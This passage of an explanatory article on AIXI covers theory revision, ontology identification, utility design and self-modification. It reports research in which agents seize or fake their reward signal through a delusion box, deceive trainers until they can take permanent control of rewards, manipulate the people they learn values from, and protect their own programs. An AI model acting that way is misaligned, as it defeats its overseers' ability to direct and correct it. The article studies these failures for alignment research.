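| 5 | 1 to 32,768 | 0.003% | 10.0% |
| 8 | 1 to 64 | 1.5% | 11.1% |
| 9 | 1 to 8 | 11.1% | 17.8% |
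| 10 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 45.0% |
| 11 | 8 to 1 | 88.9% | 72.2% |
| 12 | 64 to 1 | 98.5% | 78.9% |

To an outside observer, the agent would seem to switch theories suddenly. For eight experiments, it predicts almost exactly what the old theory predicts, and four experiments later it has almost entirely switched to the new one. But every experiment multiplied the new theory's odds by the same factor of eight.

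The delay adds a limited amount to the mixture's loss. Loss can be measured as the negative logarithm of the probability a predictor gave to what happened, so a probability of one half loses 1 bit and one eighth loses 3 bits. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) shows that, because of dominance, a mixture's total loss exceeds that of any of its members by at most the logarithm of one over that member's starting weight. This holds for every possible series of data, not only on average. In the example, the mixture loses about 3 bits more than the new theory in each of the early experiments. Its total extra loss never goes above 30 bits, give or take a tiny fraction, and nearly all of it comes before the changeover.

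A defender of the old theory might rescue it by adding the surprising results as exceptions. Rathmanner and Hutter compare this to ancient astronomers, who kept the Earth at the centre of the universe by adding epicycles, or circles upon circles, to the orbits of the planets. In the example, specifying one of ten outcomes takes about 3.3 bits, so ten exceptions add about 33 bits to the old theory's program. The patched theory gives the ten results a probability of 100% instead of 1 in 10 billion. But its starting weight is lower by the same factor, so it ends up level with the unpatched theory, or slightly behind once we count the instructions for using the list of exceptions. Its prediction for the eleventh experiment is also the same as the unpatched theory's.

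The 30-bit gap depends on the reference machine. On another machine the gap might be 60 bits, and the new theory would need 20 experiments to catch up. On yet another, the new theory might be shorter and lead from the start. Hutter acknowledges that predictions from short series of data can be arbitrary for this reason. He suggests measuring the length of each theory relative to everything scientists already know, which would make the choice of machine less important.

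### Solved or assumed away?

Hutter argues that the universal mixture solves the problem of new hypotheses, at least in theory. The class already contains every computable hypothesis, including those "yet unknown or unnamed", so nobody ever has to add one. Rathmanner and Hutter likewise write that the universal class "formally" solves the problem.

This answer does not depend entirely on the world being computable. Suppose the data come from a coin whose bias is an uncomputable number, so the class does not contain the true hypothesis. Hutter shows that the mixture will still predict nearly as well as any computable method, apart from a fixed amount that depends on the length of the method's program. If a statistician invented a new computable method halfway through, adding it to the mixture would bring only a limited improvement, because the mixture already included it.

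Sterkenburg compares this kind of argument to one from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. Reichenbach accepted that nobody can prove that learning from experience will always work, but he hoped to show that it will work if any method does. The universal mixture seems to achieve something close to this, as long as "any method" means any computable method. That restriction is reasonable because people and machines can't follow uncomputable methods.

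However, nobody can follow the mixture either, because it is not computable. Sterkenburg traces this objection to Hilary Putnam, who in 1963 criticised the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a formal logic of learning. Putnam set two conditions for a universal learning method: it should eventually detect every computable pattern, and it should be computable. He proved that no method can meet both, with the kind of argument that Hutter later used against computable predictors. The universal mixture meets only the first condition. *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018) considers whether it is enough that a program can approximate the mixture from below, and concludes that Putnam's argument still applies.

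Sterkenburg also considers computability a substantive assumption about the world that is hard to evaluate, while Rathmanner and Hutter consider it very weak. Given Hutter's result about uncomputable coins, the disagreement matters less for prediction than for the claim that the class is complete. Sterkenburg and de Heide maintain that a Bayesian agent cannot include every possible truth in its prior, "not even in theory".

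Another objection would apply even if the class of hypotheses were complete. According to *Problem of Old Evidence*, a LessWrong post, Bayesians typically deal with new theories by pretending that all hypotheses were around "from the very beginning". This is literally true of AIXI, because its definition includes all its hypotheses from the start. But a physicist trying to explain Mercury's orbit in 1900 could not have given general relativity even a small probability, because the theory did not exist yet.

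Both sides have a point, because the "problem of revision" includes several tasks. One is to decide how much to believe a new theory and how to count old evidence for it. The universal prior offers an answer to this that limited agents can use. Rathmanner and Hutter recommend that an agent with only some of the hypotheses should give a new hypothesis its universal weight and then update on all past evidence, as if it had been there all along. The agent would have to estimate that weight, since no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity exactly. Still, the food inspector would have a way to compare two explanations, contaminated strips and a careless kitchen.

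It would not help her think of the strips in the first place. AIXI has no method for finding a missing hypothesis, because none is ever missing, or for translating a goal, because its goal never refers to anything inside a model. De Blanc writes that the percept-based approach can "sidestep" ontological crises. The charge that AIXI assumes the problem away is correct for these two tasks.

The same is true of changes in what an agent can perceive. Wenmackers and Romeijn consider such changes more radical than new theories, because theories get their empirical content from the possible observations. They mention Solomonoff's class as a candidate for a complete set of hypotheses, but leave open whether anyone could specify in advance hypotheses and observations rich enough for every conceivable change of theory. AIXI's mixture doesn't settle this, because Hutter's definition fixes the possible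 percepts.

A physical agent cannot copy AIXI's mixture. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) studies agents much smaller than their environment and suggests that approaches like AIXI may not suit them.

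## What happens if the goal concerns the world instead of a reward signal?

AIXI's goal survives every change in its beliefs because the goal refers only to percepts. But this also means that AIXI has no reason to care how its rewards come about. If an engineer rewards it whenever a thermometer reads 20 degrees, heating the thermometer works as well as heating the room. The online entry *Delusion Box* recounts the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel and then stop doing what its users were trying to train it to do.

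### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) turned this worry into a formal model. In the model, a device called the delusion box sits between the agent and the rest of its environment. At each step the agent sends out an ordinary action and a program for the box. The box runs the program on the incoming observation, and the agent receives the result. At first the program leaves observations unchanged. The agent doesn't start out knowing that the box exists, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to become confident that it does.

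They compare four agents that resemble AIXI and differ only in what they value:

| Agent | What it values | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning (such as AIXI) | High rewards | Yes, to set every reward to the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet a fixed condition, as soon as possible | Yes, to produce those observations directly |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
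| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many hypotheses as possible | Not consistently |

For the reinforcement-learning agent, suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the agent gives the box a probability *p* of existing, and that it expects an average reward of *r* if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least *p*, even if the agent would get nothing in a world without a box. Leaving it alone is worth at most *pr* + (1 − *p*), even if the agent would get perfect rewards in a world without a box. Using the box is therefore better once

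$$
p \;>\; \frac{1}{2-r}
$$

An agent that averages a reward of 0.5 will use the box by the time it is two thirds sure that the box exists. An agent that averages 0.9 needs to be about 91% sure, so a higher reward for honest work delays the switch but does not prevent it.

The goal-seeking agent will use the box on weaker evidence, because the value of reaching its goal halves with every step of delay. If a single observation satisfies the goal and reaching it without the box would take ten steps, a 1 in 512 chance that the box works is enough. The prediction-seeking agent uses the box because an observation that it wrote itself is easy to predict. For the same reason, the knowledge-seeking agent has little use for the box. It learns most from observations it did not expect, and the real world is a better source of those.

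The reinforcement-learning agent changes only its reward and still sees the world accurately, but the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to give up accurate observations. *Exploratory Engineering in AI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2014) compares such behaviour to experiments from the 1950s in which rats could press a lever to stimulate the reward circuitry in their own brains. The rats kept pressing and neglected to eat. Researchers call this "wireheading".

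Ring and Orseau present their results as statements with supporting arguments, not as theorems. Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers a version that already knows the true environment, and they expect the version that has to learn the environment to behave similarly. They suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general AI, but such an agent would not help anyone who wants it to do something other than learn.

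*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) argues that better sensors would not solve the problem either. Suppose an agent gets a reward whenever its video input shows smiling human faces. A capable agent would put a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera and keep it there. If people punished every attempt, the agent would have a reason to behave well only until it could take permanent control of the rewards. A more elaborate sensor makes deception harder, but the agent will pursue the real goal only if that is the easiest way to get the reward.

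Soares considers this almost impossible to guarantee, because designers overlook shortcuts. In a 2002 experiment, researchers used an evolutionary search program to design a circuit that oscillates. The program produced one that used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers.

### Finding diamonds inside a program

Yudkowsky's test case for a goal about the world itself, described in Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, is an agent that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal seems exact, because the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. The agent has unlimited computing power, stands outside its environment as AIXI does, and meets no other agents like itself. Even with these simplifications, nobody has written a program for such an agent.

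The first obstacle is that AIXI's hypotheses are programs that output percepts. If AIXI has a webcam, the outputs are clearly predictions of the bits the webcam will send, but the rest of the program could be anything. It may contain a model of every atom in the room, but there is no general rule for finding the atoms in an arbitrary program or counting the diamonds.

In an extreme case, a program might make good predictions by simulating a whole universe, waiting for an advanced civilisation to evolve there, and getting that civilisation to predict AIXI's percepts. To count diamonds under this hypothesis, the agent would have to decode the simulated civilisation's thoughts and find a concept of diamond among them. The count would also depend on someone there having worked out how much diamond exists in the outside world. A goal of seeing pictures of diamonds would avoid this decoding, but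 the agent could then achieve the goal by putting pictures of diamonds in front of its webcam.

A designer could instead allow only hypotheses with a known format. Suppose the designer understands atoms but has never heard of nuclear or quantum physics. Arbital calls the resulting agent "AIXI-atomic". Its hypotheses are simulated universes made of classical atoms, and in every simulation a carbon atom is an object of type 6 with a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The agent's goal is to maximise the number of type-6 objects bonded to exactly four others of type 6. Since all the hypotheses have the same format, the agent can count the diamonds in each one.

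Arbital gives the design a fair chance by assuming that the classical rules, with some adjustments, reproduce everything the programmers have observed so far. The agent also knows how the state of a simulated universe determines what its webcam shows.

Then the agent sees the results of quantum experiments. None of its hypotheses directly describes a quantum universe. The simplest one that still fits is that the universe is made of classical atoms and contains an enormous computer, which simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the webcam. AIXI-atomic will try to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe outside that computer. It isn't obvious what it would do, but it would see no value in the diamonds its designer had in mind.

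In effect, the agent cares only about worlds in which carbon atoms are fundamental. Imagine a similar agent that can also consider quantum worlds, but whose goal still counts only fundamental carbon atoms. It gives quantum worlds a probability of 99.9% and atomic worlds 0.1%. An action that would create a trillion diamonds in the quantum worlds adds nothing to its expected score, because none of those diamonds contains fundamental carbon. An action that would create one diamond in the atomic worlds adds 0.001. The agent picks the second action, as it would if it gave the quantum worlds a probability of zero.

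A person in this position would probably decide that a carbon atom is "really" a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and go on making diamonds. Arbital calls this step "utility rebinding" and reports no known formula for it. It can also involve a value judgement. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, so someone has to decide whether diamonds made of it count. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee counts as a person once we describe people in terms of brain regions and mental abilities.

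The agent could ask its programmers such questions, but it would first need to identify the programmers. If its goal describes programmers as things made of classical atoms, it has the same problem identifying them as it has identifying diamonds.

Designers today know about quantum mechanics, so they would not make this mistake. But they may not know the universe's fundamental ontology, a problem Arbital calls "unknown substrate". A realistic agent would also run into trouble before it discovered new physics. It would need several levels of description, such as wings for designing an aeroplane and atoms for chemistry. It might also find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it revised its beliefs about what they are made of.

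### An agent that cannot change its ontology

AIXI-atomic never has the kind of ontological crisis de Blanc describes, because an agent whose prior and goal share a single ontology can never abandon that ontology. Surprising evidence can only worsen its predictions or, if its hypotheses are flexible enough, lead it towards a contrived explanation in the old terms, such as the giant computer. In both cases the goal still applies, but it no longer matches what the designers wanted.

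A solution must do more than keep the goal well defined, because an agent can pursue a well-defined goal without confusion even when the goal no longer reflects anything its designers cared about. AIXI's hypothesis class has the opposite weakness. It contains good models of both classical and quantum worlds, but a goal about diamonds doesn't refer to anything in them.

Soares calls the missing step "ontology identification". Measuring how well an agent achieves a goal requires looking at the environment's history, finding the things the goal mentions, and rating the outcome. He expects an accurate model of our world to contain something that roughly corresponds to atoms, but the correspondence may be convoluted and have many borderline cases.

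Ontology identification is one part of the larger problem of defining success for an agent that is itself part of the world it acts on. Soares illustrates another part with a game. A box contains ten prizes. The agent can take one prize, or it can try to take all ten by cracking the box open, which requires a very long computation. The box also contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot.

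AIXI's framework cannot express this game. Its environments respond only to the agent's actions, but here the result depends on how much heat the agent produces while working out what to do. The agent's hardware determines whether any program could crack the box without overheating, and AIXI has no hardware. A diamond-maximiser made of carbon and silicon would face both difficulties, since it would have to find both the diamonds and itself in its model.

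### Hypotheses in a readable language

AIXI-atomic failed because its language was too narrow, and AIXI has no readable language at all. Arbital suggests looking for something in between that could describe any computable series of percepts without counting every program as an explanation.

One candidate is the dynamic Bayesian network, a model that lists variables and specifies how each depends on the others from one step to the next. Such networks can imitate any computer with limited memory. They also represent causes, so a goal could refer to "whatever causes pictures of diamonds". Alternatively, the agent could search its model for things that match a description, such as objects that each contain six of one kind of particle and are bonded to four similar objects. It could repeat the search whenever its model changed.

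Neither method is safe. The best network might be one that simulates some other program, and the diamonds would be as hard to find as before. A search may also turn up several matches. Looking for causes is open to manipulation, a weakness Arbital credits to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. A distant superintelligence could run many copies of the agent in simulation. The agent could not tell which copy it was, so the most probable cause of its percepts would be whatever the superintelligence chose.

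*Natural Latents* (2025) studies which concepts would survive a change of model. It considers agents that make the same predictions about some observations but use different hidden variables. Its theorems give conditions under which a variable in one agent's model must have a counterpart in another's, and they still hold if the conditions are only approximately true. The paper also cites evidence that different neural networks tend to develop similar internal concepts.

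If "diamond" met these conditions, we would have good reason to expect a counterpart in any accurate model. But the theorems require the two models to agree about the observations in question, and old and new physics disagree about some experiments, even if they may agree about gemstones. The theorems also compare variables in one model with variables in another, and an arbitrary program in AIXI's class does not come with a list of variables.

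### Computing the goal from the agent's own model

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes that an agent should first learn a model of its environment and then calculate how good things are according to the model. Where AIXI averages over all hypotheses, Hibbard's agent uses only the most probable one, *q*. The utility of a history *h* is then

$$
u(h) \;=\; \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\; u_q(h, z)
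$$

Here *z* is one possible series of hidden states in the model, and *u* with the subscript *q* measures how good that series would be. The agent cannot see the hidden states, so it averages this value over the possible series.

Hibbard shows in two examples how this can remove the agent's incentive to use the delusion box. In the simpler one, a variable in the environment is randomly set to true or false every four steps. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses the next value. It has a sensor that shows the variable, but it can overwrite the reading.

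By experimenting, the agent can learn that the reading and the variable are separate things. If it overwrites the reading for a step or two and then stops, the earlier value reappears, so something other than the reading must have stored it. The agent's designer can therefore define the goal in terms of either one, and the choice determines whether tampering pays:

| What the guess has to match | Average score if the agent watches | Average score if it overwrites the reading |
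|---|---|---|
| The sensor's reading | 0.875 | 1 |
| The variable in the agent's model | 0.875 | 0.5 |

An agent that watches the reading is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, for an expected accuracy of 0.875. Making the reading match its guess improves on this if the goal refers to the reading, but if the goal refers to the variable, the agent then has to guess without evidence.

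This improves on a goal about percepts, but it has several limits, most of which Hibbard points out. The designer has to describe the target before the agent has learned its model. A description such as "John Smith is healthy" must then match something in the model, but it may match nothing or several things, in which case the agent may fail or keep searching. Hibbard assumes that a suitable matching algorithm exists, so the diamond problem remains. He thinks designers will know enough about the physical world to write descriptions that work.

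The protection against self-delusion also depends on uncertainty. In a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model can predict everything without observing it, so it loses nothing by blinding itself. The scheme also relies on the model being right. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it. Hibbard's results are examples, not a proof for a general class of agents.

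Using only the most probable model also brings back the problem of revision. When a new theory gradually overtakes an old one, AIXI's predictions shift smoothly, but Hibbard's agent switches models as soon as the new theory becomes more probable. It must then match its descriptions to a different set of variables. Hibbard accepts that these matches may change as the agent learns, but his method does not ensure that the new match means the same as the old one.

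### Learning the goal

Perhaps the designer need not state the goal at all. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed agents that start with many possible utility functions and learn which of them to follow. The agent gives each function a probability that depends on its history of actions and observations. It values an action *a* at

$$
\sum_{h} P(h \mid a) \sum_{U} P(U \mid h)\; U(h)
$$

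where *h* is a possible complete history and *U* is one of the utility functions. The agent judges each future by the functions that would be probable if that future came about.

The LessWrong post *value learners and wireheading* explains this with a drone that has to deliver a sandwich to a customer's home or workplace. Suppose the drone thinks the two are equally likely, delivering to the right place has a utility of 1, and phoning to ask reduces utility by 0.1. If the drone judges outcomes by its current beliefs, either destination is worth 0.5 whatever the customer says, so calling seems pointless. Dewey's rule takes into account that the drone will know the right destination after the call, so calling is worth 0.9 and the drone calls.

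Such an agent has no reason to seize a reward signal, because its goal isn't to receive rewards. But it may have a reason to influence what it learns. If the drone lets the customer's answer determine what is valuable, and the workplace is hard to reach, it could gain by persuading the customer to say "home". In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) works out when agents that learn their values have this incentive, and constructs an "indifferent" agent without it.

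Dewey's approach leaves two tasks to the designer. The first, as Muehlhauser and Hibbard note, is to tell the agent what counts as evidence about the preferences it should satisfy. The second is to supply the possible utility functions. If one of them is "make diamonds", it has to refer to diamonds in a way the agent can evaluate. Learning can help the agent choose between goals, but it does not by itself connect any of them to the agent's model.

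### Goals with no upper limit

In both proposals, the agent assigns a value to each history of actions and observations, although Hibbard's agent first uses the history to build a model. Mathematicians can therefore ask which functions of the history an AIXI-like agent could maximise, whatever those functions are meant to represent.

De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, considers an agent that gives every computable environment some probability and whose utility depends on its complete series of percepts. If the utility is computable and has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined, so the agent cannot use it to choose between policies. If the utility has no lower limit either, the expected utility is always undefined.

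The trouble comes from simple hypotheses that promise enormous payoffs. A hypothesis with a weight of 2^−100 and a utility of 2^1,000 contributes 2^900 to the expected utility. A short program can describe a far larger number than 2^1,000, so other hypotheses contribute even more. De Blanc's proof makes this precise:

1. Let *B*(*n*) be the largest number that any of the first *n* programs in a list outputs. This function grows so fast that it exceeds any given computable function again and again.
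2. For each *n*, construct an environment that agrees with everything the agent has seen so far and then produces percepts with a utility of at least *B*(*n*).
3. The probabilities of these environments shrink no faster than some computable function allows. For infinitely many of them, the utility is therefore large enough to make probability times utility at least 1.
4. A sum with infinitely many terms of at least 1 cannot settle on a finite value.

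More evidence does not help, because all the environments in the proof are consistent with it. An earlier paper, *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), reached a similar conclusion in a simpler setting, where a computable utility function has a well-defined expected value only if it is bounded.

AIXI avoids the problem because its rewards are bounded and its horizon is finite, so its total reward is bounded. A diamond-maximiser might not, since there is no obvious limit to the number of diamonds. De Blanc's theorem does not strictly apply to it, because the theorem assumes that utility depends on percepts, and a diamond-maximiser's utility depends on diamonds. De Blanc calls this assumption questionable, and compares it to caring about one's perception of family and friends instead of the people themselves. But he thinks the argument may extend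 to some other kinds of goal.

De Blanc lists other ways to avoid this problem. The agent could consider fewer hypotheses, or have a utility function that no program can calculate. The simplest option is a bounded utility function. For example, a designer could value *n* diamonds at *n*/(*n* + 10^20), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. The agent's goal would then be well defined but not quite the same as the original, because beyond a certain point it would give up a great many extra diamonds for a slightly better chance of having any.

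### Histories that break off

Some of AIXI's hypotheses assign the possible next observations probabilities that add up to less than one, so they allow a history to end early. An agent that adds up rewards can count only those received before the end, but an agent with another kind of goal needs a rule for valuing unfinished histories.

If missing probability means death, the designer has to give every unfinished history a value. If it means ignorance, the agent can use the Choquet integral, a way of averaging when some of the probability has no definite place. Wyeth and Hutter work out the consequences in their December 2025 paper on general utilities. For a utility that is never negative, it is

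$$
\int_0^{\infty} \nu(u \ge b)\; db
$$

The formula adds up, over all thresholds *b*, the probability that the hypothesis ν definitely assigns to a utility of at least *b*.

Suppose a hypothesis assigns a 30% chance to a history with utility 10 and a 20% chance to one with utility 2, and leaves the other 50% missing. Suppose also that no complete history has a utility below 2. A utility of at least 2 is then certain, which contributes 2. For thresholds between 2 and 10, only the 30% is definitely above the threshold, which contributes 8 × 0.3 = 2.4, for a total of 4.4. An ordinary average gives the same result if all the missing probability goes to the worst possible outcome, since 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4.

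In general, the Choquet integral equals the lowest expected utility among all the ordinary probability distributions compatible with the hypothesis, so an agent that maximises it plans for the worst of those distributions.

For an agent that adds up non-negative rewards, the Choquet rule agrees with AIXI's usual values as long as 0 is a possible reward, because the worst continuation is then a reward of 0 forever. Otherwise the two can lead to different choices. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, a safe action gives a reward of 1, and a risky one gives 2 but may end the interaction. The death interpretation favours the safe action. But the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, so under the Choquet rule the worst that can follow a break is a reward of 1 at every later step. Always choosing the risky action is then worth 4/3, compared with 1 for the safe action, so the agent prefers the risky one.

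The Choquet rule has the technical advantage that a program can approximate its values from below if the utility function is continuous, never negative and lower semicomputable. The death interpretation generally lacks this advantage when rewards can be negative. But the Choquet rule always values an unfinished history by its worst continuation, so it can't represent a designer who thinks an early end would be better or worse than that. Wyeth and Hutter also acknowledge that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism. They suggest that a principled way to redistribute the missing probability may be a better answer, but nobody has found one yet.

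## Can AIXI reason about changes to itself?

Damage, a power cut or a new program can change a physical agent at any time, but AIXI plans as if none of these could happen to it. Its equation has a maximisation at every future cycle, so AIXI assumes that it will always pick the best action given what it has seen by then. In the two-button example, it valued pressing left at 1.8 because it assumed it would switch buttons if the first press failed. An engineer could prevent that switch by altering AIXI's program between the two presses, but the equation has no term for this possibility.

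AIXI can't represent a change to the rule it uses to choose actions, because each of its hypotheses describes only how the environment responds to those actions. It can represent some kinds of damage. An environment program can ignore the agent's actions from some cycle onwards, or swap left and right, so AIXI can consider that a wire may have broken. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the obstacles to formalising agents that are part of their world, points out that such agents have to reason about themselves as physical systems with modifiable parts, something traditional models of rational action leave out.

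### The anvil argument

Suppose AIXI runs on a computer inside a robot it controls, and an anvil is within reach. AIXI can learn that anvils crush computers, including the one inside the robot. But it still plans to go on choosing actions after that computer is crushed, so it might drop the anvil on itself to see what happens.

*The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) examines possible remedies in a dialogue between a critic and Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI. Xia first suggests giving AIXI a sensor that scans AIXI's transistors, so that it could learn which hardware states go with which behaviour. The critic replies that AIXI would still expect its future actions to follow from its memories in the usual way, however well it predicted the sensor's readings.

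Xia next proposes training. A human could lower the reward a little whenever AIXI lifts the anvil or walks towards a cliff. The critic has three objections:

- AIXI would learn to avoid what its trainers consider dangerous. If it expected them to overlook an unusual threat, it would expect no punishment and have no reason to be careful.
- A small punishment near the edge does not rule out a large reward at the bottom of the cliff. AIXI might think the possibility worth testing.
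- AIXI would notice that punishments come only when someone is near the button. Once the trainers left, it could find out that the cliff edge is harmless, and then go further.

Watching another machine break would not teach AIXI that it can break, either. People see others die and conclude that they are mortal too, but AIXI's hypothesis class does not contain AIXI, so it has no model of an identical agent that it could apply to itself.

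Another remedy is to add programs that can halt or print a special symbol for death. The critic objects that these programs are longer, so AIXI gives them less weight. Suppose two programs predict everything AIXI has seen, but one contains an extra rule that ends the percepts when the computer breaks. If the rule takes 20 bits, this program has about a millionth of the other's weight. The computer has never broken, so no evidence has changed the ratio.

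Readers of Bensinger's dialogue disputed this step. One argued that a program modelling the whole physical world needs no special rule for the anvil, and would need an extra rule only to keep percepts coming from a crushed camera. Another answered that every program in the class must already treat the agent's computer as special, because it has to pick out the percepts that arrive there. They disagree about the lengths of programs that nobody has written, and who is right may depend on the reference machine.

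The reader who gave that answer also imagined AIXI running on several machines that share data. Each time one machine broke, AIXI would lose its ability to see and act in one place. After a few losses, it could predict the effect of losing the rest. This seems a plausible way to learn what destruction does, but it requires some machines that the agent can do without.

Bensinger suggests replacing AIXI's hypotheses with two-part hypotheses. One part would describe a simple, lawful universe, and the other a "bridge" from physical events in that universe to the agent's experiences. An agent could then consider worlds in which it does not exist. The dialogue does not provide the mathematics for assigning probabilities to these hypotheses.

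### What AIXI can believe about death

The dialogue underestimates AIXI in one respect. AIXI's class needs no added symbol for death because it already contains programs that stop producing percepts and compute forever. In a comment on the dialogue, Cole Wyeth points out that such a program could be the most plausible hypothesis in some situations. Martin and colleagues, who interpret the missing probability as the chance of death, also stress that an agent can take death into account without representing it explicitly.

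Death always counts as a reward of 0, so changing the reward scale can make an agent seek death. Suppose an agent knows its environment and can either die now or live for ten more cycles with a reward of 0.7 in each. Living is worth 7 and dying is worth 0, so the agent chooses to live. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, so that the scale runs from −1 to 0 instead of 0 to 1, living is worth −3 and dying is still worth 0, so the agent chooses to die.

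A designer can avoid this by adding an explicit death state whose reward shifts with the others. The reward for dying would then go from 0 to −10, and living would still be better by 7.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using the effect as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became able to, and nobody would have to specify a danger threshold that the agent might evade. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself a risk, and that it is hard to design a relatively safe way for the agent to end its operation.

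Experience can also mislead AIXI about its own safety. For example, AIXI might be in an environment that has a 10% chance of killing it in each cycle, but initially give equal weight to an otherwise identical environment that never kills it. If AIXI survives 50 cycles, the weight of the dangerous environment falls to 0.9^50 times that of the safe one, and AIXI considers the environment it is actually in only about 0.5% likely.

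### Comparing what it did with what it would have done

Wyeth has discussed the anvil problem with Hutter and reports, in the comments on Bensinger's dialogue, that Hutter does not expect it to matter in practice. Hutter's view is roughly that an agent with a camera will see its own hand at work and build a model of its body from that. He also notes that people believed in immaterial souls for most of history and mostly functioned well enough.

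People have pain, though, which discourages them from damaging their bodies long before they understand how their bodies work. Wyeth would give AIXI an equivalent by connecting sensors that lower the reward when something threatens the hardware. AIXI would not need to know what its body is for. This is close to Xia's training proposal, except that sensors need no trainer nearby. They can still detect only the kinds of damage that their designers anticipated.

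Wyeth's other reply concerns a gap in AIXI's definition. If an engineer holds a magnet to the robot's circuits, the right arm may move when AIXI would have moved the left. The history then contains an action AIXI would not have chosen. Under the usual convention, AIXI accepts the recorded action and carries on as well as it can from there. Wyeth compares this to taking over a video game from a friend who has played badly. You learn nothing about the game's rules from the friend's mistakes, and AIXI likewise learns nothing about the magnet.

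Wyeth's modified version works out what AIXI would have done at each past step, given the percepts up to then, and uses those actions in place of the recorded ones. When it calculates "left" but its camera shows the right arm moving, its hypotheses now have to explain the mismatch, and a short explanation will involve the magnet.

Wyeth proves that this agent handles interference as AIXI would handle any other feature of its environment. Let *f* be a rule, possibly random, that turns intended actions into actual ones. If *f* interferes with the modified agent, each series of percepts has the same probability as when ordinary AIXI acts in an environment with *f* built in. If *f* is computable and the original environment is in AIXI's class, the environment with *f* built in is too. The agent could therefore learn from harmless interference that physical events in its computer affect what its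 body does. It could infer that an anvil might do so permanently, and avoid the anvil for that reason.

This reply works only if engineers arrange the harmless interference before the robot can reach an anvil, and if the agent can see what its body actually does. It also requires exact knowledge of what AIXI would have done, but a real machine can only approximate those actions. With more computing power, it might recalculate an old decision, get a different answer, and mistake its own earlier error for outside interference. Wyeth suggests that such a machine might conclude that more computing power reduces interference, which would give it a reason to improve itself, but has not been able to prove this.

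The modified agent also never comes to believe that its choices depend on its brain. It treats its choices as given and learns when they fail to take effect in the world. This may be enough to protect it from damage, but it does not let the agent predict how a changed version of itself would choose.

Paul Christiano raised almost the opposite worry in *AIXI and Existential Despair*. He imagined a computer running an approximation of AIXI inside an indestructible box, with one input wire and one output wire. If the agent discovers the laws of physics, it can explain the output wire's signals as the result of the computer's circuits. It may then doubt that its decisions have any effect and start to behave erratically, because its choices would depend only on far-fetched hypotheses under which those choices still matter.

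Wyeth replies that AIXI's hypotheses receive the agent's actions as input, so they don't have to encode them. Using that input to explain the signals takes fewer bits than deriving them from physics, as long as the input and the physics agree. This answers Christiano if the agent's record of its actions matches what comes out of the box. Wyeth also argues that hypotheses under which actions make no difference add the same amount to the value of every option, so they cancel out. That argument does not fully answer Christiano, who was concerned about what remains after the cancellation.

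### Paying an agent to become simple

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring began a series of formal studies in 2011 by letting AIXI-like agents rewrite their own programs. In one test case, the Simpleton Gambit, the environment offers an agent a higher reward than it could get any other way if it turns itself into a program that can only repeat a default action. LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* explains that an agent that maximises utility will accept.

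Suppose the agent averages a reward of 0.9 per cycle and is offered a reward of 1 in every future cycle if it becomes a simpleton. Its intelligence is useful only as a means to reward, so it accepts, which is correct by its own standard. But if the offer turns out to be false, the agent can no longer do anything about it. If a simpleton would get no reward in that case, the agent should accept only if it is more than 90% sure that the offer is genuine.

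In their companion paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment read and overwrite the agent's program, which makes the agent mortal. They also give the agent access to the delusion box. Under reasonable assumptions, the reward-maximising agent behaves just like an agent whose only goal is survival. Because it can already give itself the maximum reward, it only needs to protect the program that does this.

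### Three ways to value a changed future

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems will tend to preserve their goals rather than rewrite them, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's future versions also pursue it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that whether it holds depends on how the agent calculates value.

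In their model, each action has two parts, one that affects the world and one that selects the policy or utility function the agent will use in the next step. To value such an action, the agent needs to settle which utility function scores the future and which policy will choose its later actions. They compare three combinations of these choices.

A **hedonistic** agent scores each future step with the utility function that it will have by then. An **ignorant** agent scores everything with its current function, but assumes that its current policy will go on choosing its actions even if it has just replaced that policy. A **realistic** agent also uses its current function, and takes into account that the new policy will be in charge. Its value for an action at time *t* is

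$$
Q_t^{\text{re}} \;=\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,u_t(h_k)\Big]
$$

where *h* with the subscript *k* is the history up to step *k*, *u* with the subscript *t* is the current utility function, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later steps count for less. The average 𝔼 covers futures in which each new policy really does choose the actions that follow it.

The paper's example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets rewards for winning. A bug lets it submit a command that makes its utility function always equal 1. To see how the three agents differ, suppose γ is 0.9, honest play is worth 0.5 per step, and an agent with the new function plays carelessly and earns 0.1. The agent can make one good move in the same step as the change.

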